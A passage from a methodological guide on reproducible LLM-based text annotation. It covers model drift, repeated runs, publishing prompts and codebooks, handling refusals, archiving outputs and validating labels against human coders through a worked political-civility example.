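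The objection weakens any claim that people code more consistently than LLMs. Nakamura and colleagues made a better balanced comparison, with several kinds of human coder, but did not follow anyone over several months. The objection does not affect the finding that matters more to someone writing up a study, which is that labels from the same model changed between rounds.

A snapshot should protect against deliberate changes to the model, but the provider can still change how it runs the model. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, looked for such changes in one snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-08-06. They sent it the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025, 6,930 times in all, and scored each answer from 0 to 1. Average performance showed no trend over the three months, but it rose and fell in cycles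 lasting from about nine hours to a week. Together, these cycles accounted for 20% of the variance and could move the score by up to 0.14.

Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers may save computing power at busy times, for instance by sending some requests to a quantized copy of the model. The scores alone cannot confirm this. The 20% refers to the variance of averages over ten answers. Individual answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, so chance alone would give an average of ten a standard error of about 0.08, whereas no single cycle had an amplitude above 0.017. The study covered one problem and one model at temperature 1, which is too little to assume that a labelling task would behave the same way.

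If the two-party team labelled all of Party A's posts on Monday and all of Party B's on Saturday, a change in the service between the two days would look like a difference between the parties. Sending the posts in random order takes little effort and spreads any such change over both parties.

### Upgrades and retired versions

Moving to a newer version can change results much more. Sunkavalli had 12 LLMs from four providers grade 1,400 English essays and 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. Every model graded each essay at least three times. In all five comparisons between an older and a newer model from the same provider, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, the average score shifted by more than chance would explain. The largest shift was 133 points, or 13% of the scale. A school that switched models between two year groups could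 have recorded a 133-point drop even if both groups wrote equally well.

Correlation with human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 models, yet the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on average, a gap that the correlations alone would not have revealed. In four of the five comparisons, agreement with humans changed along with the scores. This refuted Sunkavalli's prediction of "silent drift", in which an upgrade shifts the scores but leaves agreement with humans unchanged.

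These upgrades were between versions with different names, so readers could have seen the change in any paper that reported its snapshot. The upgrades also combined changes in the model with any changes in how the platform ran it. The audit therefore provides evidence about the drawbacks of switching versions, but little about how often a provider changes a model without notice.

The provider restricted one of the 12 models, Claude Sonnet 4, as a legacy model after it had graded the Portuguese essays but before the English round. Sunkavalli kept the complete Portuguese data and used no substitute, as the preregistration required, so the English results cover 11 models. The two-party team can reduce the risk of losing a model partway through by checking for announced retirement dates before it starts and doing its repeat runs straight away.

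### Rescoring a fixed anchor set

To detect changes in a model during a project, researchers can have it rescore a fixed set of texts on a schedule and after every version change. Sunkavalli had every model grade the same 12 essays at temperature zero at the start of data collection, when the work ran into a new day, and at the end. The check was meant to detect changes that produce no error message. It also showed that Claude Sonnet 4 was no longer available, although any failed request would have shown this too.

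Comparing each text with its own earlier score makes even a small anchor set useful, because differences between texts cancel out. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version shifts. Detecting the smallest shift would have required about 100.

Yes-or-no labels carry less information than scores out of 1,000, so they need more anchor posts. Suppose a new version changes the label of 2% of posts. With 20 anchor posts, the chance that none of them changes is 67% (0.98²⁰). With 200, it is below 2%. The two-party team could use its 500-post validation sample, which would also show whether the new labels are better or worse. It should first run the old version twice on the same posts, since some labels will change even without an upgrade.

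If the anchor set reveals a shift, the team should not combine labels from the two versions as they stand. Sunkavalli recommends adjusting the scores to a common scale first. For short posts, relabeling the whole dataset with one version is usually simpler.

### Repeating the task and reporting the spread

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera regard a labelling run as one draw from a distribution of possible runs. They recommend running the same prompt on the same model version repeatedly, computing an accuracy measure for each run, and reporting the centre and spread of the scores. They use the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*).

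The F1 score can stay steady between runs even when many labels change. Suppose two runs each mislabel 25 of the 500 validation posts, so both are 95% accurate. Their labels are identical if they mislabel the same 25 posts, but they disagree on 50 posts, or 10% of the sample, if their errors don't overlap. For this reason, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also look at how many items change labels between runs. They add that even a few changes can affect the downstream analysis if they fall on influential observations, so researchers should also compute the final estimate for every run.

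The share of items that flip rises with the number of runs. The sarcastic post has a 60% chance of being labelled "uncivil", so two runs will disagree about it 48% of the time, but five runs will include at least one disagreement 91% of the time. Authors should either give the number of runs or report the average disagreement between pairs of runs, which does not grow as they add more.

For the two-party study, with ten runs, a short table would be enough. The figures are invented.

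| Quantity | Result over ten runs |
|---|---|
| F1 score on the 500 validation posts | Mean 0.84, range 0.82 to 0.86 |
| Posts that did not get the same label in every run | 412 of 10,000 (4.1%): 260 from Party A, 152 from Party B |
| Gap between the parties | Mean 5.0 percentage points, standard deviation 0.2 |

The breakdown by party takes no extra labelling, and it shows that the model's labels vary more between runs for Party A's posts. The ten gaps are close together, so this variation barely affects the result, but their closeness does not show whether the labels are correct.

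### Why averaging does not make the labels accurate

Averaging several runs reduces random variation and leaves systematic error untouched. If a model's scores are off by *b* on average, and vary randomly between runs with standard deviation σ, the expected squared error of an average over *K* independent runs is

*b*² + σ²/*K*.

If a grader scores essays 100 points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 30 between runs, the typical error is about 104 points for one run and about 100 for the average of ten. Averaging more runs cannot bring the error below 100.

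With yes-or-no labels, researchers usually take the majority label across runs. This reduces errors on items the model usually labels correctly but increases them on items it usually mislabels. If the sarcastic post is actually civil, a single run mislabels it 60% of the time, and a majority of five runs mislabels it 68% of the time. With many more runs, the majority label is almost certain to be wrong, and the agreement between runs may give readers false confidence.

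In Sunkavalli's audit, one or two runs were enough to bring each model's consistency with itself to at least 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Yet on three of the four sets of English essays, repeated grading was still less accurate than a second trained human. Recalibrating against human scores helped more. Between 30 and 100 human-scored essays were enough to remove most of the error that recalibration could remove, mainly by correcting each model's overall harshness or leniency. It is therefore worth paying for repeat runs until the labels are stable, and then spending the money on human labels instead.

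### Recovering the same distribution

If a single run is one draw, an outsider who gets slightly different labels has not necessarily failed to reproduce the study. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera therefore allow margins for a rerun, which has to recover the same distribution of results even if no run matches exactly. Researchers have long used methods with random steps, such as bootstrapping, but could make them repeat exactly by setting a seed. This is often impossible with a hosted LLM, so Timoneda and Vallejo Vera ask for the same centre and spread instead. For the two-party study, an outsider would make ten new runs and compare their gaps with the original ten.

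This is a sensible standard, but an unstable measure can pass it easily. If the original gaps had ranged from −1 to 11 percentage points, almost any rerun would fall within the range, and the study would count as reproducible even though it had not established which party is less civil. Researchers therefore have to judge the width of the distribution as well as whether the rerun falls within it.

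The standard also assumes that the distribution does not change over time. Tschisgale and Wulff point out that if it does, many runs made in one afternoon will give a precise estimate for that afternoon only. Repeating a few runs on other days and at other hours would test this with little extra work, provided the authors record the times.

### The case for open-weight models and its limits

Most of these difficulties are smaller when the researcher holds a copy of an open-weight model, which no provider can replace or withdraw. Spirling has argued for open-weight models for this reason, and McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, urge psychologists to prioritise them. The low variation of the local Llama model in the study by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling also supports using open-weight models.

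A researcher with a local copy can also remove the effect of batching. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a free program for running LLMs. This mode slows the work down by about 34% on average, a minor delay for a labelling job that would otherwise take three hours.

Deterministic operation would slow commercial services more, because their servers rely on large batches for efficiency. In one *LLM-42* (2026) test, a server generated 845 tokens per second for ten simultaneous requests and 931 when an eleventh was added. The paper suggests that such slowdowns may be why deterministic operation is largely confined to debugging and verification.

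Open weights alone do not make a study reproducible. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) warn in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* that small differences in settings or computing environment can change the output of both open and proprietary models. Running the same model files on a different graphics processor, for example, may change a few labels. The report on a local model therefore needs some details about the computing environment that users of hosted models usually cannot supply.

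| Detail | Hosted commercial model | Local open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider and snapshot | Name, size and exact revision of the downloaded files |
| Quantization | Usually undisclosed | Number of bits per parameter, and the method |
| Software | Access route | Program and version; deterministic mode on or off |
| Hardware | Usually undisclosed | Type and number of graphics processors |
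| Batch size | Outside the user's control | Value used |

The benefits of public weights also depend on running the model locally. Sunkavalli used 12 graders, including Llama and Qwen models, whose weights are public, but called them all through the same commercial platform. A team that does this still depends on the platform's hardware, batching and version names, although others can download the public weights and try to repeat the work.

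An open model may also be worse at the task. A local model that gives identical labels in every run is still a poor choice if it misses half the uncivil posts and a hosted model finds nearly all of them. The two-party team can test both on its validation sample. If the open model does about as well, there is little reason to use the hosted one. If it does clearly worse, the team can use the hosted model for its main result and add the open one as the second model that Baltes and colleagues recommend.

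## Publishing the prompt, the codebook and the outputs

Even with the right model snapshot and settings, an outsider needs the prompt and codebook to repeat a labelling run, and the outputs to recompute the results. All three are plain text, and for the two-party study they would take up about as much space as one photograph.

### A full record of the instructions

Most services divide a prompt into a system prompt, which describes the task, and a user prompt, which contains the text to label. Fang and colleagues recommend putting the context, the task and the expected output in the system prompt and only the text in the user prompt. Authors should publish both prompts exactly as the script sent them, except for a placeholder where each text goes.

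Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, offer a good template for a codebook's contents. They rewrote three political science codebooks so that people and models could work from the same document. Each category has a label, a short definition, clarifications of what else it includes, negative clarifications of what it excludes, and, optionally, worked examples of both. The prompt opens with a general instruction and closes with a reminder about the form of the answer. A reader could not infer from the label "riot" alone that their codebook on violence in Pakistan uses it for a violent clash between two sizeable groups but classes a clash between students and the police as a "violent political demonstration".

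The prompt is rarely identical to the codebook the human coders used, so readers need both. Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, document the conversion from codebook to prompt well. They took three codebooks from experimental economics and had an LLM remove the greetings, payment details and software instructions. They divided the rest by hand into background, theory and classification rules, and assembled their prompts from these parts. The paper also includes the instructions given to the LLM for removing this material. Zupic (2026), in *A Human-Centered Workflow for Using Large Language Models in Content Analysis*, calls the converted codebook a "promptbook".

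Comparing the prompt with the codebook shows whether the model and the humans worked from the same rules. If the two assistants' codebook includes a rule that quoting someone else's abuse is civil, and the prompt omits it, some of the model's apparent errors are only differences in instructions.

Authors should also explain how they arrived at the final prompt. In the papers that Desai and colleagues reviewed, researchers mostly justified a prompt by pointing to their human coding guidelines, citing earlier work or testing a few versions. For nine of the 50 tasks, they refined the prompt by informal trial and error against human labels or similar data. A log is enough if it has one line per version with the date, the change, the reason and the posts on which the team tried it. The log helps to reveal selective prompting, which a later section discusses. It also shows whether the team tuned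 its prompt on the same posts it used to measure accuracy. If the team revised the prompt eight times to fix errors on the 500 validation posts, the model's accuracy on those posts will overstate its accuracy on the other 9,500.

### The same prompt with and without a definition

The two-party team could have written this:

> Is the following post civil or uncivil? Answer with one word.

Or it could have written this:

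> Label social media posts by politicians as civil or uncivil.
>
> A post is uncivil if it insults, ridicules or threatens a person or group.
>
> Count as uncivil: sarcasm that ridicules someone; insults aimed at a whole party or its voters.
>
> Do not count as uncivil: harsh criticism of a policy, decision or record; abuse that the author quotes to report or condemn it; swearing aimed at nobody.
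>
> Example of an uncivil post: "Only a fool like Hale would sign this."
>
> Example of a civil post: "This budget is a disaster and will ruin family farms."
>
> Answer with one word: civil or uncivil.

Both prompts will produce 10,000 plausible labels, but a reader can't show that a label from the first is wrong, because the team never decided what would be right. The second prompt's rules let her identify an error when the model labels a furious attack on a budget as uncivil. She can also hire new coders to apply the same rules, and she can find gaps in them. For example, politicians often call their opponents liars, but the prompt doesn't specify whether this is an insult or a harsh comment on the opponent's record.

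The rules can change the result even if the model applies them perfectly. Say that 120 of Party A's 1,000 uncivil posts and 30 of Party B's 750 only quote abuse. The gap between the parties is 5 percentage points if the team counts these posts and 3.2 if it excludes them. Both figures are valid, but they answer different questions, and readers need the written rule to know which one the team answered.

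In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith (2025) compared how four well-known codebooks define a protest. One requires at least three participants and excludes violence by the protesters, online protests and labour strikes. Another has no minimum size and includes both violent and online protests. The correct label for a sentence about angry young people smashing shop windows can therefore differ between datasets. Halterman and Keith distinguish a bare label, a dictionary definition, and a stipulative definition, which is written for the study with its own rules for inclusion and exclusion. They think most social science needs stipulative definitions. When Desai and colleagues applied the same scheme to their 50 tasks, they found a bare word or short phrase in 29 and a stipulative definition in only four.

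### Definitions that make the labels worse

A more detailed codebook does not always improve a model's performance. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith removed parts of the Pakistan codebook and measured how well Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, sorted news reports into 12 categories. They averaged the F1 scores for the categories, weighting each by its size.

| What the prompt contained | F1 |
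|---|---|
| Full codebook | 0.53 |
| Everything except the reminder about the form of the answer | 0.42 |
| Labels and definitions only | 0.20 |
| Labels only | 0.29 |

Adding definitions to bare labels lowered the score from 0.29 to 0.20, although the full codebook did much better than either. Halterman and Keith suspect the model was relying on the usual meanings of the label names rather than on the definitions. Other tests support this. Performance fell when they replaced the names with neutral codes or attached them to the wrong definitions. The models they tested also did poorly when a category came with an arbitrary extra rule, such as excluding any document that mentions an elephant.

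These were small models from 2023 and 2024. Çelebi and Penczynski tested newer and mostly larger ones, and their results depend on the concept. One task was to judge how many steps ahead a player in a voting game was thinking, a technical idea from game theory. GPT 5.4 was 47% accurate with a one-line description and 81% accurate with the full codebook text. When the task was to decide whether a chat message contained a promise, the full text made almost no difference to GPT 5.4 (73% and 74%), and a large Qwen model did slightly worse with it (71% and 66%). Worked examples helped GPT 5.4 on both tasks. These figures exclude items on which the two human coders disagreed, so accuracy on a full dataset would probably be lower.

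Everyone has a rough idea of incivility, as they do of promises but not of game theory, so the two-party team may well find that its long prompt matches the assistants' coding no better than its short one. Even a better match would not prove that the model follows the rules. He, Murugesan and colleagues (2026) found in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* that clearer codebooks substantially improved classification, but that models could still fail when the label names, the category order or the pairing of labels with definitions changed.

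If the short prompt works better, the team can use it, but it still has to publish the definition, because the definition determines what counts as a correct label. Desai and colleagues similarly say that a precise definition doesn't always need to go into the prompt, but that researchers need one to validate the output.

A gap in the definition also affects the human labels. In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith simulated a study meant to measure the effect of peaceful protests. Peaceful protests slightly raised the outcome and violent ones sharply lowered it, but the codebook did not specify whether violent ones counted. Each simulated dataset had 10,000 LLM labels and 1,000 expert labels, and they used the expert labels and a standard statistical method to correct for the LLM's errors. The corrected estimates were right on average when the codebook was complete. When it was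 incomplete, they were biased no matter how accurate the LLM was, because the experts had followed the same incomplete rules.

The simulation assumes that violence strongly affects the outcome, so it shows that this bias can occur, but not how common it is. Halterman and Keith propose two tests of whether a codebook is complete enough. It should cover everything that specialists consider relevant, and two experts who work separately, using only the codebook, should agree almost perfectly. Halterman and Keith limit both tests to concepts for which a full set of rules would settle every case. Outsiders can apply the tests only to a published codebook.

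### From the model's answer to a row in the dataset

The model returns text, which a script has to turn into a label. Only four of the 27 papers that Desai and colleagues reviewed explain how they did this. The step is easy to get wrong. For example, a script that looks for "civil" will also find it inside "uncivil" and could mark every post in the two-party study as civil. That mistake is obvious, but one may go unnoticed if the script handles one-word answers correctly and misreads only the occasional longer one.

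In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith took the first valid label that appeared in the answer. They also read a sample of Mistral-7B's answers by hand. For the Pakistan data, every answer followed the instructions on allowed labels, but for a codebook on party manifestos with 142 categories, 45% of the 62 sampled answers did not. Some gave several labels and others gave labels that did not exist. For one sentence in favour of education spending, the model answered "WELFARE_POSITIVE (or EDUCATION_POSITIVE)". A first-match rule would record this as welfare, a category that explicitly excludes education, and the dataset would not show that the model had also given the education label.

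Many services can now restrict a model's answer to a fixed structure, which makes the label easier to extract. Çelebi and Penczynski did this and needed no text matching. Researchers still need to report the rule, because a model with only two permitted answers may have to give one of them for a post in a language it can't process. A third option, such as "cannot tell", would make these cases visible.

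Retries also need a rule. Resending a request after a network failure is harmless, but resending it because the model refused to answer selects among the model's possible responses. Suppose for one vicious post the model refuses 80% of the time, answers "civil" 15% of the time and answers "uncivil" 5% of the time. A script that resends the request until it gets a label will record "civil" with 75% probability. Readers of the final dataset could not distinguish this label from one the model gives every time.

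Researchers sometimes also correct labels by hand. If a research assistant reads only the posts marked uncivil and changes the labels that look wrong, this removes false positives but leaves the missed cases, so the count of uncivil posts can only fall. Researchers should record the model's label and the corrected label in separate columns, along with how the assistant chose which posts to read and whether she could see the party.

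A table can account for every post. In this invented example, the columns for the two parties are the important part.

| Step | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts sent | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Network failures, all successful on retry | 14 | 11 |
| Blocked by the provider's content filter | 85 | 17 |
| Refused by the model | 15 | 3 |
| Longer answers that the script turned into a label | 31 | 24 |
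| Labels changed by hand | 0 | 0 |
| Posts in the analysis | 4,900 | 4,980 |

A single sentence can provide much of this information. Çelebi and Penczynski state that they made 703,253 calls between 24 March and 6 April 2026 and that 702,809 succeeded, so readers can see that failures were too rare to affect the overall results.

### Refusals and blocked items

A content filter usually returns an error code, while a refusal is ordinary text that the script has to recognise. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) states its rule in full: a response is a refusal if it contains "I cannot", "I can't" or "I'm not able", or if it is shorter than 50 characters. The rule suits the long written answers in that study, which did not apply it to numerical ratings. In the two-party study, the rule would discard every valid label, because labels such as "uncivil" are shorter than 50 characters. If the team also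 asked for explanations, the rule could discard a correct explanation that quotes a politician saying "I can't stand her".

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) used a second LLM to identify refusals and found this more reliable than keywords. The paper includes the full prompt for that step and each model's refusal rate. A report should also identify the snapshot of the second model.

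LLMs can refuse a large share of requests to process sensitive material. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) used LLMs to code interviews with survivors of firearm violence, and on average the models refused 44% of the requests. Refusals were mostly triggered by graphic descriptions of the violence, even though the prompt explained that the request came from researchers. Explicit language and African American English also triggered refusals, and one racial slur almost always did, even when the speaker was not using it as an insult. Dropping the refused passages would remove much of what the survivors said about the violence, and would probably remove more from some speakers than from others.

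The effect on a comparison depends on who loses the posts. Suppose the blocked posts are all uncivil, and let *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> be the shares of each party's uncivil posts that are lost. Dropping them multiplies the odds ratio between the parties by

(1 − *r*<sub>A</sub>) ÷ (1 − *r*<sub>B</sub>).

If both parties lose the same share, this factor is 1 and the odds ratio does not change. The percentage gap shrinks from 5 points to 4.7 if each party loses 10%. With the losses in the table above, 10% for Party A and 2.7% for Party B, the odds ratio falls from 1.42 to 1.31. If Party A had lost 300 posts instead, the percentage gap would have fallen to 0.2 points.

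The counts by party let a reader set limits on the gap, even without knowing that the missing posts were all uncivil. If all 100 of Party A's missing posts were civil and all 20 of Party B's were uncivil, the gap would be 3.0 points, and in the opposite case it would be 5.4. Party A would be less civil in both cases. Without the counts, the reader could not rule out that the filter had produced the gap or hidden a much larger one.

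Not every refusal causes bias. Desai and colleagues mention one study in which dropping refusals didn't change the overall results, and another in which the model seemed to refuse texts that gave no clear signal. The two-party team doesn't have to guess which case applies, because two assistants can label the 120 blocked posts in an afternoon and the team can then put them back into the analysis. It should do the same for any blocked posts in the validation sample, because otherwise its error rate will cover only the posts that the model labeled.

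### An attempt to rerun 18 published studies

*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examines whether outsiders can use the materials published with 85 papers on LLM experiments from two leading software engineering conferences in 2024. Of these papers, 69 used OpenAI models, and 18 of the 69 seemed at first to have complete code and data. Only five of the 18 had materials complete enough to run.

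The team ran the experiments up to 30 times, with a budget of $500 per study, and checked whether each published figure fell within the range that covered 95% of the new results. Of the five studies, two reproduced only in part and three did not reproduce. One of the three had reported that LLMs correctly translated 79.9% of programs from Python into other languages. In 15 new runs, the figure was between about 46% and 55%.

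Most of the attempts failed for reasons other than the models themselves. Among the 18 studies, six had missing files, six had problems with unspecified versions of software libraries, five had programming errors, and five depended on models that OpenAI had since withdrawn. Some had several of these problems. Of the 85 papers, 35 provided no code or data, and another 15 provided too little to work with.

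The cause of the failed reproductions is less clear. The paper on translating programs named GPT-4 but not the snapshot, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one. The drop from 80% to about 50% could come from a different version or from some other difference in the setup, and nobody can now tell which. Angermeir's team deliberately did not ask the original researchers for help, though doing so might have let them reproduce a few more studies. The partial successes also need careful interpretation. In one, the precision of a single configuration varied between 50% and 82% from run to run, so almost any plausible published figure, including the actual 75%, would have fallen within that range.

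The conferences had also checked some of these materials and awarded badges for reusable ones. About half of the papers with that badge no longer met its requirements a year later. One paper with a lesser badge, for availability, linked to an expired repository.

### What to put in the archive

Angermeir and colleagues tested whether the experiments would run again, and some never will. One study mostly used code-davinci-002, which OpenAI has withdrawn. If its researchers had archived every output, anyone could still recompute the published scores.

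The most valuable file is the raw output, with one row for each call to the model. Each row needs the post's identifier, the run number, the time, the snapshot name the service returned, any error or filter code, and the complete answer before the script changed it. The parsed label and the final label go in separate columns. A reader who disagrees with the parsing rule can then apply a different one to the original answers without calling the model.

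The other contents are:

- the system prompt, user prompt and codebook as text files, with the log of earlier versions
- the scripts that call the model, parse the answers and run the statistics, with the version of every software library
- each assistant's labels for the validation sample, from before they settled their disagreements
- the posts, or the means of finding them
- a short guide saying which script produces which number in the paper

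The assistants' separate labels are easy to overlook. Once the team has merged them into one agreed label per post, nobody can calculate how often the assistants disagreed, or whether the model made its errors on the same posts they disagreed about.

The archive needs a persistent identifier, usually a DOI, which continues to point to the same deposit even if the web address changes. Repositories such as Zenodo, where Çelebi and Penczynski deposited their data, provide one for free. A link to a project page on a code-sharing site is not a substitute, because the owner can edit or delete the files. Before submitting, it is worth having a colleague download the archive to a clean computer and try to produce the main table. This test would have exposed many of the missing files and library problems that Angermeir and colleagues ran into.

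### When some of the material has to stay private

Some authors have good reasons to withhold material. That rarely justifies withholding everything, and in most cases outsiders can still recompute the statistics.

| Material | Recompute from the labels | Rerun the model | Judge the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential records | Yes, if privacy rules allow release of the labels | Only with authorised access | Only with authorised access |
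| Licensed text | Yes | Yes, for readers who can obtain the text | Yes, for the same readers |
| Hazardous material | Yes | Only for vetted researchers | Only for vetted researchers |
| Agent systems | Yes | Yes, but the agent may take different steps | Yes, from a full log |

When records are confidential, the codebook and most of the prompt are usually safe to publish, but the outputs and any examples in the prompt may reveal private information. A hospital team that put three real patient notes into its prompt has to replace them with invented ones in the published version and disclose the replacement. Raw answers may quote the record, so the team may have to release only the extracted values. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of the full output file, a short code computed from the contents that changes if anyone alters the file. An auditor with access to the hospital's system can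 later use the hash to confirm that she has the same outputs the team analysed, then label a sample herself and publish the error rate without releasing any records.

For **licensed text**, such as newspaper articles or social media posts, authors can share identifiers, labels and a script that downloads the text for anyone entitled to it. Angermeir and colleagues did the same for other people's code, using software that downloads each study's files when someone runs it, so they do not redistribute material released without a licence. The weakness of this approach is that texts can disappear before someone downloads them. Politicians may be especially likely to delete their worst posts, in which case a later download will lack uncivil posts, much as a filtered dataset does. With the authors' complete table of labels, a reader can count the missing posts by party.

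**Hazardous material** is harder to publish because the text readers need to see may itself be dangerous. If a study uses an LLM to judge whether chatbot answers would help someone make a toxin, the researchers can publish the general criteria, the prompt with technical details redacted, the label for every answer and a table of agreement with human experts. Readers can then check the arithmetic and understand the categories, but they must still trust that answers labelled "harmless" were harmless. An independent expert can reduce that reliance on trust by labelling a random sample under a confidentiality agreement, provided the researchers let the expert publish the result whatever it is.

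**Agent systems** pose a different problem because researchers may be willing to publish the prompts but did not write most of them. An agent is an LLM that chooses its own steps, such as running a search and reading the results before it answers. If the two-party team had used one to look up the background to each post, the text the model read for post 4,000 would have included its own earlier notes and a news page as it stood that afternoon. When Angermeir and colleagues assessed papers with changing prompts, they accepted an explanation of the template. That works well when the prompt is a fixed text with one gap in it, but an agent's template determines only a small part of what the model reads.

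The best record is a full log of every message, every tool the agent used and every document it retrieved, along with the fixed instructions and the code. A reader who doubts a post's label can then check whether, for example, the agent confused two politicians with the same surname. If the log contains copyrighted pages, researchers can replace each one with its address, the time of retrieval and a hash. Readers may then be unable to see the original text, because the page may have changed, but they can use the hash to check whether the page they find is the one the model was given.

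## Measuring the model's errors against human coders

If the prompt, codebook and outputs are archived, anyone can look up a post and judge whether the model labelled it correctly. To learn how often the model is wrong across all 10,000 posts, people have to label a sample by hand and compare their labels with the model's. How much they learn depends on how they choose and label the posts.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

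The error rate has to hold for posts nobody checked, so the team must choose the sample at random. Posts a researcher picks as good examples are probably easier to code than the rest. In the simplest design, every post has the same chance of selection, here 5%. The team can also give some posts a higher chance, as long as it records each post's chance and weights the results accordingly.

Leaving out the weights can badly distort the result. Suppose the team wants more uncivil posts in its sample, so it draws 200 of the 1,750 posts the model flagged and 200 of the other 8,250. The assistants find 117 uncivil posts in the first group and 8 in the second. Without weights, the model appears to have flagged 117 of 125 uncivil posts, or 94%. But each post in the first group represents 8.75 posts, and each post in the second represents 41.25. With these weights, the model flagged about 1,024 uncivil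 posts and missed about 330, so its recall is 76%.

The coders need training. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained three assistants for three weeks to code published papers. The assistants practised on ten papers, discussed their mistakes one-to-one, and then coded five more. Even then, they matched the lead authors on only 81% of yes-or-no questions. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* also lists 20 details to report about human labelling, including the number of coders, their recruitment and pay, their guidelines, and how the team settled disagreements.

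Coders also have to work without seeing the model's answers. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 crowd workers to mark themes in excerpts from community conversations, and showed only some of them labels suggested by a model. The same GPT-4 labels had an average F1 score of 0.47 when measured against people who had worked alone and 0.79 when measured against people who had seen the suggestions. One theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, was marked in 4 excerpts without suggestions and in 19 with them. Seeing the suggestions did not save the workers time.

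*The LLM Effect* (2024) describes a similar shift among experts, who might be harder to sway than crowd workers. Their agreement with a model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% once they saw its suggestions. Some of the changes may have been corrections, but the labels were no longer an independent check on the model. Coders hired online may also consult a chatbot without telling anyone, and Nakamura and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to make this harder.

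The two assistants should each label every sampled post alone, and the team should calculate their agreement before they discuss any differences. The raw percentage is not enough. Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of coders, is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected from the mix of labels).

When Nakamura and colleagues coded texts for commercial issues, pairs of coders agreed 90% of the time, yet alpha was 0.37. Few texts raised such issues, so coders who mostly answered "no" would often have agreed by chance.

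The team needs to split its 500 labelled posts at random before it writes the prompt. It can reread 100 of them as often as it likes while revising, but it leaves the other 400 alone until the prompt is final. Such a split can show that a result is weaker on new data, as it did in *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026). Wang and Song explored 30% of their test material, fixed their hypotheses and analysis, and then ran the analysis once on the rest. One effect on a model's ratings of job applicants was 0.36 points in the exploratory part and 0.15 in the held-out part, where it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

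### How many posts to label

Sample size depends mainly on how rare the class is, because only uncivil posts count towards recall. To estimate a recall of about *R* to within ±*h*, with 95% confidence, the team needs roughly

1.96² × *R*(1 − *R*) ÷ *h*²

uncivil posts. Dividing by the share of posts that are uncivil gives the total to label. The table assumes a recall of about 80%.

| Share of posts in the class | Posts to label for ±10 points | Posts to label for ±5 points |
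|---|---|---|
| 15% | 413 | 1,640 |
| 5% | 1,240 | 4,920 |
| 1% | 6,200 | 24,600 |

Simple random sampling is impractical for a class that makes up only 1% of posts. The team would do better to oversample posts that a word list or a second model flags and then apply the weights.

Published samples can be far too small for rare classes. Desai and colleagues found a human-labelled sample of 50 posts from a collection of 68,000. If 2% of the collection belonged to the class of interest, the sample would contain about one such post. Mei and colleagues report that researchers very rarely calculate the sample size in advance.

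### The result for 400 posts

Suppose the two assistants resolve their disagreements and label 60 of the 400 posts uncivil. The figures are again invented, and the model does worse here than in earlier examples.

| | Model: uncivil | Model: civil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: uncivil | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Humans: civil | 34 | 306 | 340 |
| Total | 82 | 318 | 400 |

All the usual measures come from these four counts.

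| Measure | Calculation | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (48 + 306) ÷ 400 | 88.5% | 85% to 91% |
| Recall | 48 ÷ 60 | 80% | 68% to 88% |
| Precision | 48 ÷ 82 | 58.5% | 48% to 69% |
| Specificity (share of civil posts labelled civil) | 306 ÷ 340 | 90% | 86% to 93% |
| False omission rate (share of "civil" labels that are wrong) | 12 ÷ 318 | 3.8% | 2% to 6% |

These are Wilson intervals, which behave better than the textbook formula in small samples. For a proportion *p* out of *n*, with *z* = 1.96, the limits are

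[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*).

The model's accuracy of 88.5% is only slightly higher than the 85% that a program would score by labelling every post civil. About four in ten of the model's "uncivil" labels are wrong, and it flags 20.5% of posts when the assistants found 15%. A model that found only 14 of the 60 uncivil posts and never flagged a civil one would also make 46 errors, and so have the same accuracy, but it would put the share of uncivil posts at 3.5%. A reader who sees only the accuracy therefore cannot tell whether the study overstates incivility by a third or misses most of it.

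Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected from how often each side uses each label,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₑ is 0.15 × 0.205 + 0.85 × 0.795, or 0.7065, so kappa is (0.885 − 0.7065) ÷ 0.2935, or about 0.61. The model that finds only 14 uncivil posts has a kappa of 0.34, and the program that labels everything civil has a kappa of zero.

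Kappa changes with the share of posts that are uncivil. With the same recall and specificity, it would be 0.70 if half the posts were uncivil and 0.21 if 2% were. This makes kappa hard to compare across datasets, and the four counts are more useful to a reader than any summary of them.

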